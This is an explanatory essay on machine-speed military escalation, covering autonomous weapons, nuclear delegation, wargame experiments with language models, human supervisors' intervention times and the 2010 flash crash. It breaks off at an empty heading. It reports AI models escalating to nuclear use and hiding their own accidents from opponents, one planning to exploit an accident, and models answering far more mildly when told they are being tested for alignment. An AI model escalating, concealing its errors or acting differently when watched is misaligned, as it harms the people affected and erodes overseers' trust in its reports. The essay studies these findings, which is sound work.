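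Trust between states is hard to build because delegation is nearly invisible. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may amount to one checkbox in a weapon's software. An autonomous drone can look identical to a remotely controlled one, and its owner could turn autonomy back on minutes after an inspection. Two states that would both prefer restraint may therefore delegate because each suspects the other has. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because cheating can be punished later, but that works badly when cheating is hard to detect and the first battle may decide the war. Altmann and Sauer favour a treaty ban, backed by tamper-resistant records of who ordered each attack. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer again argued that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits.

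It is less clear that states are already racing. Scharre fears an arms race in speed, but he disputes that the United States and China are in an AI spending race. According to Rodriguez's summary of his view, AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and the two countries are competing mainly over how well they adopt it.

### Cyber defence as the strongest case

The claim that an opponent who removes human approval forces others to follow is most convincing in cyber defence. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief supports it with the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. The average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. AI tools can now find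 flaws and propose repairs, but if a repair waits an afternoon for human approval, attackers may exploit the flaw first.

The tracker measures how soon attacks appear, not whether the attackers' software acted without human approval. Defenders have to respond either way, so they have a strong case for faster repair. According to the article in The Cipher Brief, a reviewer who only rubber-stamps decisions causes delay and adds little safety.

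But repairing one's own software does nothing to the other side, so two rivals could both repair their networks in milliseconds without giving each other anything to react to. The best argument for removing human approval therefore applies to acts among the least likely to escalate. The risk of escalation rises when a defensive agent may act on machines outside its own network, as the first agent did in the invented case when it disabled a foreign server. The opinion piece also calls for rules that separate reversible acts from irreversible ones and contained effects from uncontained ones. A government could follow that advice by delegating repairs and keeping human approval for anything that touches another state's systems. It would still face pressure to relax the rule, because stopping an attack at its source may be quicker than repairing every target.

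### The fear of losing quickly

Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their own capability to accept riskier automation. The United States, which is fairly confident in its forces, has little reason to take that risk. A less secure state may worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese officials tend to have this priority.

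Conventional war could create the same fear. If one side's autonomous forces set a pace that the other cannot match, the slower side's leaders may worry that they will lose before they realise they are losing. They might put nuclear forces on higher alert, give field commanders authority to launch, automate parts of the launch process or adopt a policy of striking first. If they believed that their regime or their control over nuclear weapons was about to collapse, they might use the weapons. Because leaders' fear drives this escalation, it can happen when only one side has fast weapons. It can therefore occur even where Altmann and Sauer's mechanism, which requires two sets of machines to react to each other, does not.

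Leaders may take these steps even if the threat is exaggerated. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI-guided drones could destroy a fleet of missile submarines. The attacker would have to find and track each submarine and bring a weapon within range, probably for the whole fleet at nearly the same time. A government that wrongly believed this was possible might still delegate its launch authority.

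The same study argues that automation can also give leaders more time. Software can sort through more sensor data than analysts could watch, as the US Defense Department's Project Maven began by doing with drone video. Leaders who can see that no attack is coming have less reason to assume the worst, and a rival who knows it is being watched this closely has less reason to try a surprise attack. Communications that are faster and harder to disrupt also help. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and confirming the warning and transmitting orders takes 12. If automation cuts the 12 minutes to 4, leaders have 26 minutes to decide instead of 18.

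These arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. Automating detection and communication shortens the intervention time, while automating the reaction shortens the exchange period. Horowitz and colleagues add that faster reactions might help a state that adopts them alone but harm both sides if its rival adopts them too. They refer to the strategist Thomas Schelling's "premium on haste", the advantage that a crisis may give to whoever acts first.

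AI may not give leaders better information either. During the Cold War, the KGB built a computer program, VRYAN, to compare American and Soviet strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Scharre says its inputs included the stocks in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior officials. Intelligence officers tended to report what fitted their leaders' fears, and the program turned those reports into alarming assessments that strengthened the fears. A modern system might process its inputs far better, but no nuclear surprise attack has happened, so its designers would have no real examples to train or test it on.

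Autonomous weapons could also change the balance between conventional forces. A state facing much stronger robotic forces might rely more on nuclear threats, but cheap commercial technology might narrow the gap and make such threats less necessary. Horowitz and colleagues do not settle what the net effect would be, though they consider the potential risks large. They reason from history and deterrence theory, and by "automation" they mostly mean software that follows fixed rules. AI agents could adapt to a wider range of situations than such software, but they would also be harder to predict.

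### Automatic retaliation

Nuclear deterrence has a credibility problem because leaders whose country has been devastated may gain nothing by retaliating, and an attacker might hope that they would hold back. A state can try to remove this hope by building a machine that retaliates without its leaders' approval.

Strategists often explain commitment with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it, because only the other can now avoid the crash. Horowitz and colleagues think automated retaliation would be like tearing out the wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window. The commitment is in software, which a state cannot easily show its rival, so the state gives up its own flexibility without necessarily deterring anyone.

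The delegation game becomes a game of chicken if accidents still subtract 1 from a state's payoff but the interaction between the machines subtracts 8 instead of 2. Mutual delegation then gives each state −9, which is worse than the −8 that the slower state gets. Each state wants to commit first and make the other back down. The worst outcome occurs when both commit without knowing that the other has.

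Credibility also conflicts with safety. A commitment to retaliate deters less if leaders can cancel it with a phone call, but if they cannot cancel it, they cannot stop the machine from retaliating by mistake. Suppose automatic retaliation cuts the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but has a 3 in 1,000 chance each year of firing on a false signal. Although the system would halve the risk of attack, it would double the country's total yearly risk of nuclear war, from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000.

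The Soviet Perimeter system seems to have been less automatic than its reputation suggests. Former Soviet officials' accounts differ, and some deny that the system ever entered service. In the version that Horowitz and colleagues piece together, leaders would activate it during a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system would check its contact with the military's General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They would make the final decision on whether to launch the rockets that would transmit launch codes to missile silos.

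Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which makes no sense if its purpose was to frighten Washington. Former officers said it was meant to calm Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. This automated commitment may have given them more time to decide, but because it was secret, American leaders could misjudge the risks Moscow was willing to run.

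An attack can be hard to call off even when the weapon is slow. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo Status-6, also called Poseidon, has a reported top speed of 70 knots. Horowitz and colleagues calculate it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If Russia could not recall it, the two governments would be negotiating an end to the war while a nuclear strike was on its way. A recall signal would help, but radio works poorly under water, and an enemy might try to exploit the link.

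Politics can also make an automatic threat hard to revoke. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a fictional scenario in which leaders tighten their drones' automatic red lines during negotiations to look tough. When the drones begin to fight, loosening the rules would look weak to voters. The incentive is familiar from real politics, since a leader who has advertised a threat as automatic would be embarrassed to switch it off.

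### Objections and the record of restraint

Political decisions have set the pace of most wars. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, though accidents have often raised tensions. Leaders would still have to be willing to treat a fast exchange between machines as a reason to fight. This is a strong reason to doubt that machines would draw two calm governments into a major war, but a weaker one in a crisis where both governments already expect an attack and have only minutes to judge what their machines have done.

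Scharre says that senior American officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, even though official policy does not require it. Officers can give a soldier an order as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", and Scharre is not confident that an AI system would understand the consequences as a soldier would. The Belfer Center expects that, during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the risk of escalation would lead American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced mines. Fear of automation might even prevent wars, since Horowitz and colleagues suggest that leaders who consider it unreliable may be less willing to engage in brinkmanship.

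Still, commanders may delegate decisions to machines even if they would rather not. The Belfer Center also expects better defences against drones to make the need for fully autonomous weapons more urgent, and Scharre thinks militaries will eventually set aside their caution and adopt what works on the battlefield. He expects the broader shift to take several decades, which leaves time to write rules, though habits of caution could also fade in that time.

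CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, went further and found that common fears about AI in war were out of step with the technology or ignored how armed forces use weapons. Weapons operate within a larger process of planning and control, and CNA judged the risk from these concerns to be low. However, it measured risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces, rather than by escalation. One side's careful process also cannot control how the other side's machines respond, and AI has advanced greatly since 2018.

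No flash war is on record, but there have been few chances for one, since it requires two rivals that have both delegated important decisions to machines. Automated air defences have existed for decades, yet Scharre notes that forces have not widely used their automatic modes in conflicts. Even ten suitable crises without a flash war would not settle the matter. If each had a one-in-four chance of producing one, there would still be about a 6% chance that none did. Writers have therefore mostly had to rely on scenarios. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys constructs five involving the United States because scholars had largely neglected the strategic effects of these weapons. Such scenarios can help explain how escalation might happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

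Cyber conflict is the best historical comparison, since states have fought in fast networks for years, and researchers have often found restraint. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20 of them, mostly at a low level. In 2019 Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they can take a long time to prepare, their effects are uncertain and often limited, and a state may lack access to the right target when it wants to retaliate.

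This restraint comes from a period when people chose the targets, prepared the operations and decided whether to respond, so the conflict moved slowly even though the software was fast. AI agents could weaken some of the reasons for restraint by finding flaws within minutes and keeping many options ready for retaliation. Other reasons, such as leaders' fear of starting a larger war, do not depend on preparation time. But that fear can restrain an exchange only if someone who feels it has to approve the next attack.

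## Experiments with simulated crises and human supervisors

If AI agents choose the next attack, it matters whether they show any of the restraint that fear produces in people. Researchers have begun to test this by putting AI models in charge of fictional countries in simulated crises. Others have studied the people who supervise fast machines, measuring how late or how carelessly they intervene.

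### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models lead two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

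On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then signaled its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Each side committed before seeing what the other had done. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's 44 rungs. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, and the other 21 applied pressure, from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

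Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model took a nuclear step, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of carrying out an action one to three rungs higher than the one chosen. The simulation told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the harsher action.

Every game included nuclear signalling, and in 95% of them both sides signalled. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this figure includes every action at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher rungs are only threats of a strategic strike, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be somewhat lower.

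Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was warned that the side striking first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other. The accidents could lead to full-scale war only because GPT-5.2 had already climbed to within three rungs of the top of the escalation ladder.

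Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation prompted models to consider telling their opponents when an action had been unintended, but none did. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival had "a consistent escalation bias". Gemini planned to exploit one of its own accidents, which it thought had made it look more reckless than it was. Keeping quiet may have been reasonable in this game, since an opponent had no way to check an apology. Even so, the models' silence suggests that a hotline between two automated forces would be of little use unless the systems were instructed to report their own errors and could prove them.

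### Deadlines and the reward for escalating

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude's wins fell from six out of six in open-ended games to two out of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, so testing it only in open-ended crises would have made it look very cautious.

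The deadline may not explain the whole change. As Payne acknowledges, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so its effect is hard to separate from the scenario's. In one of these scenarios, the leader was warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the government's survival was at stake and the leader was told to consider all options. But GPT-5.2 also reached the nuclear rungs in two deadline scenarios with lower stakes, a race for mineral rights and a standoff over territory.

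*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the effect of a deadline in a simpler experiment. Pairs of AI agents chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking a passive opponent and the worst was being attacked while passive, while mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Every game could last at most ten periods. War broke out in all 80 games in which the agents knew this limit and in 65% of the 80 in which they did not.

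Game theorists would expect this result. In the last period there is no future cooperation to protect, so both sides should attack. Each side can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack in the period before, and so on back to the start. Real crises also have deadlines, such as the minutes before an incoming missile lands. An agent that avoids escalating while it has time might escalate once it calculates that its last chance to act is passing.

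Chupilkin also found that war became less common, at 42.5%, when agents could send each other non-binding public messages. With three agents instead of two, the war rate rose to 81.3%. Some of this rise is expected because a third agent adds another chance for an attack. If agents chose independently, a 65% rate with two would become about 79% with three. The experiment therefore supports the idea that having more agents raises the risk of war, but not that each agent becomes much more aggressive when others are added.

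In Payne's study, no model ever picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Models de-escalated only by becoming less violent. The mildest action any of them took was to return forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

However, the scoring made concessions a poor move. After each turn, the side on the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent did not would immediately lose territory. Casualties did not affect who won. The models never saw the numbers behind the ladder, but they saw the territorial balance after every turn and could work out which moves gained territory. The tournament is therefore better evidence of how models play a game that rewards escalation than of how they would weigh a real war. It is still of some use,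 because a military agent might well receive a goal that rewards escalation in the same way, such as holding as much territory as possible.

Nuclear moves usually did not make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up. After actions at the level of tactical nuclear use or above, they de-escalated 18% of the time according to the main text and 14% according to an appendix. In the remaining cases, some opponents held steady and others escalated.

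The outcome also depended on which models played each other. Two copies of Claude began nuclear signalling or worse by the fourth turn, and their game ended in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each pair played only one game, in different scenarios, so the contrast could be partly due to the scenario or to luck. But it fits the earlier point that escalation depends on how both sides react.

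### From the first studies to newer models

Payne's tournament followed two experiments from 2024 that shaped the debate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues put eight AI agents, all using the same model in any given run, in charge of one imaginary nation each for 14 simulated days. Every day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios (neutral, invasion and cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

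All five models escalated at first, and the researchers found no pattern that would let them predict when a model would escalate. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only one not trained on human judgements of good and bad answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models produced some.

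The other early study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared 107 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. People and models broadly agreed, but the models' responses could be more aggressive and changed more with details of the scenario. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people, giving much the same answers whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

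The models in both studies are now several generations old. The largest body of evidence on newer models comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 151 scenarios written by experts. Half concerned a crisis or conflict, and the model had to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked every question five times. They collected about 380,000 answers.

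Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. By contrast, nearly every game in Payne's tournament went past the threshold for nuclear use. The incentives differed, since nobody scored the benchmark's answers, but repetition also matters. Payne's games involved about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of 31-decision games would include it at least once.

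The answers also varied between runs of the same question. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

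The models' answers also depended heavily on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. An earlier test, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* (2025), found nearly the opposite pattern, with eight older models recommending more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China. The two studies asked different questions, and Jensen and colleagues warn that some differences between countries may reflect real military doctrine. Even so, the contrast makes it hard to assign a model a general level of aggression.

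Even the language of the question can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) scripted the first nine rounds of an escalating conflict and had models decide only the tenth and last. Some recommended a nuclear launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a report on a wargame between AI-led nuclear states, League and Dawson (2026) answer the title's question with "We Don't Know". That seems fair, since training data, safety training, scoring rules and wording could all contribute, and few experiments have varied one of them at a time.

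### Whether instructions can restrain a model

If wording has such large effects, a user might be able to make a model less aggressive just by asking. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in the neutral scenario from Rivera's wargame. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to escalate readily. Each action scored from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear one, and they ran each version of the game ten times.

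Their most effective instruction was for the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. This cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. An instruction to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut it by 28%, while a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. The researchers also lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to almost 0. That reduced the score by 48% and made the runs more alike.

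Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results give good reason to think that users can do better than careless prompting. But the game still escalated even with the best instruction, and the average score had reached 6.5 by the final day, compared with 11.1 without the instruction.

The experiment also gave the instruction to all eight nations, since one model played them all with the same prompt, whereas a real government can instruct only its own agents. As the growth model showed, restraint by one side may still be enough. A more useful test would instruct only half of the nations and check whether the others de-escalated or took advantage of the instructed half. In Payne's open-ended games, other models consistently beat GPT-5.2 when it showed restraint.

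It is also unclear whether an instruction makes a model more cautious in general or only signals which answer the tester wants. In a second experiment, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the questions began with an added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for all 20 models, and for one it fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

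The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low chances of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, so Chupilkin could also estimate how much each factor influenced the answers. Without the extra sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. When the sentence was included, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. There was no clear evidence that the models as a group gave civilian deaths more weight.

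This result limits what any of these experiments can establish, although, as the study makes clear, it does not show that the models were being deceptive. A model may recognise a wargame as a test without being told, and could then appear calmer than it would be in use. It could also treat the wargame as fiction and choose actions that it would avoid in a real operation. Testers would need to compare behaviour in obvious tests with behaviour in settings that resemble ordinary work.

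### People playing against autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which people made the decisions for rival states whose forces included autonomous systems. Unlike the model experiments, the wargame explored how people deal with the consequences of what a fast machine has done on their behalf. Players could choose how much autonomy to give the systems, and some used that choice to signal resolve.

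The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This is closer to machine-speed escalation than anything in Payne's tournament, because the machines acted first and people then had to deal with the consequences. However, it was a single exploratory game, and no comparison group played the same crisis with slower systems. The organisers of a wargame also have to decide how quickly the imaginary machines respond and what they do, so a game like this can show how people behave after a machine escalates, but not how likely a real machine is to escalate.

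Wong and colleagues also conclude that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Payne's models misread accidents, which is consistent with this, although people misread accidents too. Wong and colleagues suggest that forces with people aboard may deter better than unmanned ones. A state that puts its own people at risk shows that it is serious, and leaders may tolerate the destruction of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew, as Trump's response to the loss of a drone in 2019 indicated. The researchers call for more wargames and for checks on whether new weapons, or new ways of using them, could cause escalation.

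CSIS ran a series of crisis games in early 2023, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, in which players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival great power. The researchers varied how much the players knew about the rival's use of AI. This design can test whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people more willing to take risks, but not what happens when a player's own AI system recommends an attack.

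That effect matters because governments are more likely to use language models as advisers than as commanders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear use. If a model tends to propose nuclear threats, the danger depends on whether officers ignore its proposals or approve them all. Jensen and colleagues leave for future work whether models' tendencies change people's decisions. They also have no human answers to their scenarios, so nobody yet knows whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often.

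### How people supervise machines

Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how often people would follow a bad recommendation. In one, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so trained officers might behave differently. But the result suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make supervisors rely on it too much until they learn more.

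Automation can also make people more likely to miss problems it doesn't flag. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag events, students using it missed more of them than students without it. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. If two sides' agents each classify their own reactions as routine defence, neither may raise an alarm, and supervisors who rely on those alarms could miss the exchange.

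Research on automated cars provides some of the clearest measurements of how long people take to intervene. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been busy with another task. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers had control once the automation switched off but needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily.

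The driving studies cannot provide an estimate of intervention time in a military system. A driver already knows how to drive and can see the road, but a network analyst who takes over in the middle of an exchange has to work out what two sets of agents have done to each other, perhaps from thousands of log entries, and then get authority to act. The studies do show that a quick reaction is only the first part of an intervention, so a test that measures only the time until the operator presses a button will underestimate how long the intervention takes.

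Performance also falls when one person oversees too many machines. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested this with 42 US Navy personnel, who monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Performance began to decline once operators were busy about 70% of the time. In the earlier queue model, ten reviewers could just keep up with 300 requests an hour if they never stopped working. Keeping each reviewer busy less than 70% of the time would require 15 reviewers.

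This limit depends on how much attention each machine requires. Better automation lets one person supervise more machines while they run smoothly, but many of them may need attention at once in an escalating exchange. The number one person can supervise in calm conditions could therefore be too many in the kind of crisis the supervisor is there to handle.

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect officers under pressure from machine-speed operations to find ways of clearing the backlog rather than simply fall behind. Some would approve many small recommendations as a single decision. Others would accept the AI's recommendations without proper scrutiny. Still others might change the system's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more decisions automatically. In each case the organisation could still claim to have a human in the loop.

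Hill and Gerras argue from psychological theory, reports from officers who have used targeting software, and a comedy scene about workers on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up, without an experiment of their own. Their prediction is plausible because it fits the studies of automation bias and workload. It is harder to accept their conclusion that autonomous lethal systems are probably inevitable and that fast warfare must redefine the limits of human control. A military could instead respond to the bottleneck by sending people fewer decisions or employing more reviewers, and a commander can slow some operations down. The argument also compares human control with machines that work as intended. If Payne's and Jensen's results generalize, removing the bottleneck might remove a force's only check on inconsistent and sometimes extreme recommendations.

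### Measuring speed and escalation together

None of the experiments with AI models measures machine-speed escalation itself. Turns in Payne's tournament have no fixed length, and the score would have been the same whether the models took a second or a day over each move. The games therefore provide evidence about willingness to escalate, but not about whether a person could have stepped in. The supervision studies do measure delay, but the cars and missiles in them were not reacting to an opponent's machines. Operators who were late performed worse, but no conflict escalated while they delayed.

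Combining the growth factor from one kind of experiment with the intervention time from the other in the growth model would be unreliable, because each affects the other. As with the review queue, a faster exchange lengthens the intervention time. The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 2,400 a turn. At 240 words a minute, a person would need ten minutes to read a single turn. Supervisors can also change the growth factor before they stop anything, for instance by ordering their agents to respond more mildly.

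An experiment that combined simulated crises with human supervisors would need AI agents on both sides that act in real time instead of taking turns. Each side would also need a trained supervisor who could stop or restrain its agents but couldn't see the other side's screen. The researchers would then vary the time between exchanges, say from two seconds to ten minutes, while keeping the agents, goals and information the same. If war became more common only in the fast games, speed would be the likely cause. A second comparison could replace one side's agents with a recording that doesn't react. Any extra escalation against live agents would then come from feedback between the two sides, not from the agents' own aggressiveness.

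The scoring would have to account for the harm war causes, so that escalating isn't automatically the best way to win. It should also penalise needless stops, or a supervisor could succeed by switching everything off in the first minute. Some crises should therefore contain a real attack and others only a false alarm. To measure the intervention time, the researchers would record separately when each supervisor noticed the exchange, understood it and decided what to do, and when the stop took effect. They would also count the harmful actions in the meantime. The supervisors would need other duties, because someone who has been told to expect an emergency is far more alert than someone in the sixth hour of a quiet shift.

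Such a study would be expensive. Suppose that 10% of slow games and 20% of fast games ran out of control. Researchers would need about 200 games at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a supervisor on each side, those 400 games would have 800 places to fill with trained people.

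## Failures of automated markets, cloud services and power grids

Some failures of civilian automation show escalation and human delay together, which the experiments did not. Stock exchanges, cloud companies and grid operators log events to the second or finer, and investigators have used these logs to establish what triggered each failure, how it spread, when people understood it and what stopped it.

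### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices had been falling for most of the day, mainly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the company could have given the sale to a broker or managed it manually. The company instead used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

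That rule was safe only while heavy trading meant that many investors wanted to buy. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long. Within minutes these programs were reselling the contracts, partly to each other. Each resale added to the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

By a rough calculation, if each contract the program sold changed hands four times in the next minute, volume would rise by four contracts and the program would sell another 0.36. The feedback would grow by itself only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times a minute. The crash therefore probably also needed other sellers, who sold because prices were falling.

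From 2:41 to the end of 2:44 the E-Mini fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheaper futures and selling shares, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 also fell about 3%. The E-Mini lost another 1.7% in the 15 seconds from 2:45:13. High-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts in those seconds, about half of all the trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

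The rapid resale concealed a shortage of buyers who intended to hold their contracts. Mother Jones (2010) quotes official figures showing that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to increase them bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds under a rule designed to prevent a cascade of falling prices. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. Once trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to recover. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 over the next few minutes while prices were rising.

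The pause applied only to the futures. In the stock market, sharp price moves had automatically stopped many trading firms' systems, and staff had to check that the data was correct before trading again. Each stop protected the firm that made it but left the market with fewer buyers. Some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, so a few shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, sold for one cent, while some in the auction house Sotheby's sold for $100,000. By 3:00 most prices had returned to realistic levels.

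### Disputed causes

The main official account of the crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its final findings identified the fund's large sale as the trigger. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected that the order was a legitimate hedge and that more than half of it traded while the market was rising. The second point is correct, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were sold after the market's low. But it does not rule out the order as the trigger, because the first 35,000 were sold when the market was short of buyers.

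The fund's method of selling may have mattered as much as the amount. It had apparently made only one earlier sale of this size. People handled part of that sale, which took five hours, according to the blog post *Causes of the May 6th “flash crash”*. The program took 20 minutes. A trader working over five hours would have had time to notice that prices were collapsing and wait.

CME Group also maintained that automated trading had helped steady the market, but the regulators found that high-frequency firms sold aggressively during the fall and that many then withdrew. In a 2014 paper for the CFTC, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by insisting on trading immediately, ahead of slower participants.

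In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with market manipulation. On the day of the crash, he had used a program to place about $200 million of sell orders that he meant to cancel, and had replaced or modified them 19,000 times. The CFTC said he was at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance. But he appears to have switched the program off about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, so it could have helped create the conditions for the crash but not the rapid exchange itself.

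The economists Cheng Gao and Bruce Mizrach found similar breakdowns in US share trading in every year from 1993 to 2011, including years when people still did most of the trading. The number in 2010 was not unusual. Sudden crashes can therefore happen without fast machines, although fast machines leave less time to respond. The trigger of the 2010 crash remains in dispute, but there is much wider agreement that automated selling and the withdrawal of automated buyers made the fall worse.

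### Knight Capital and price jumps too fast for people

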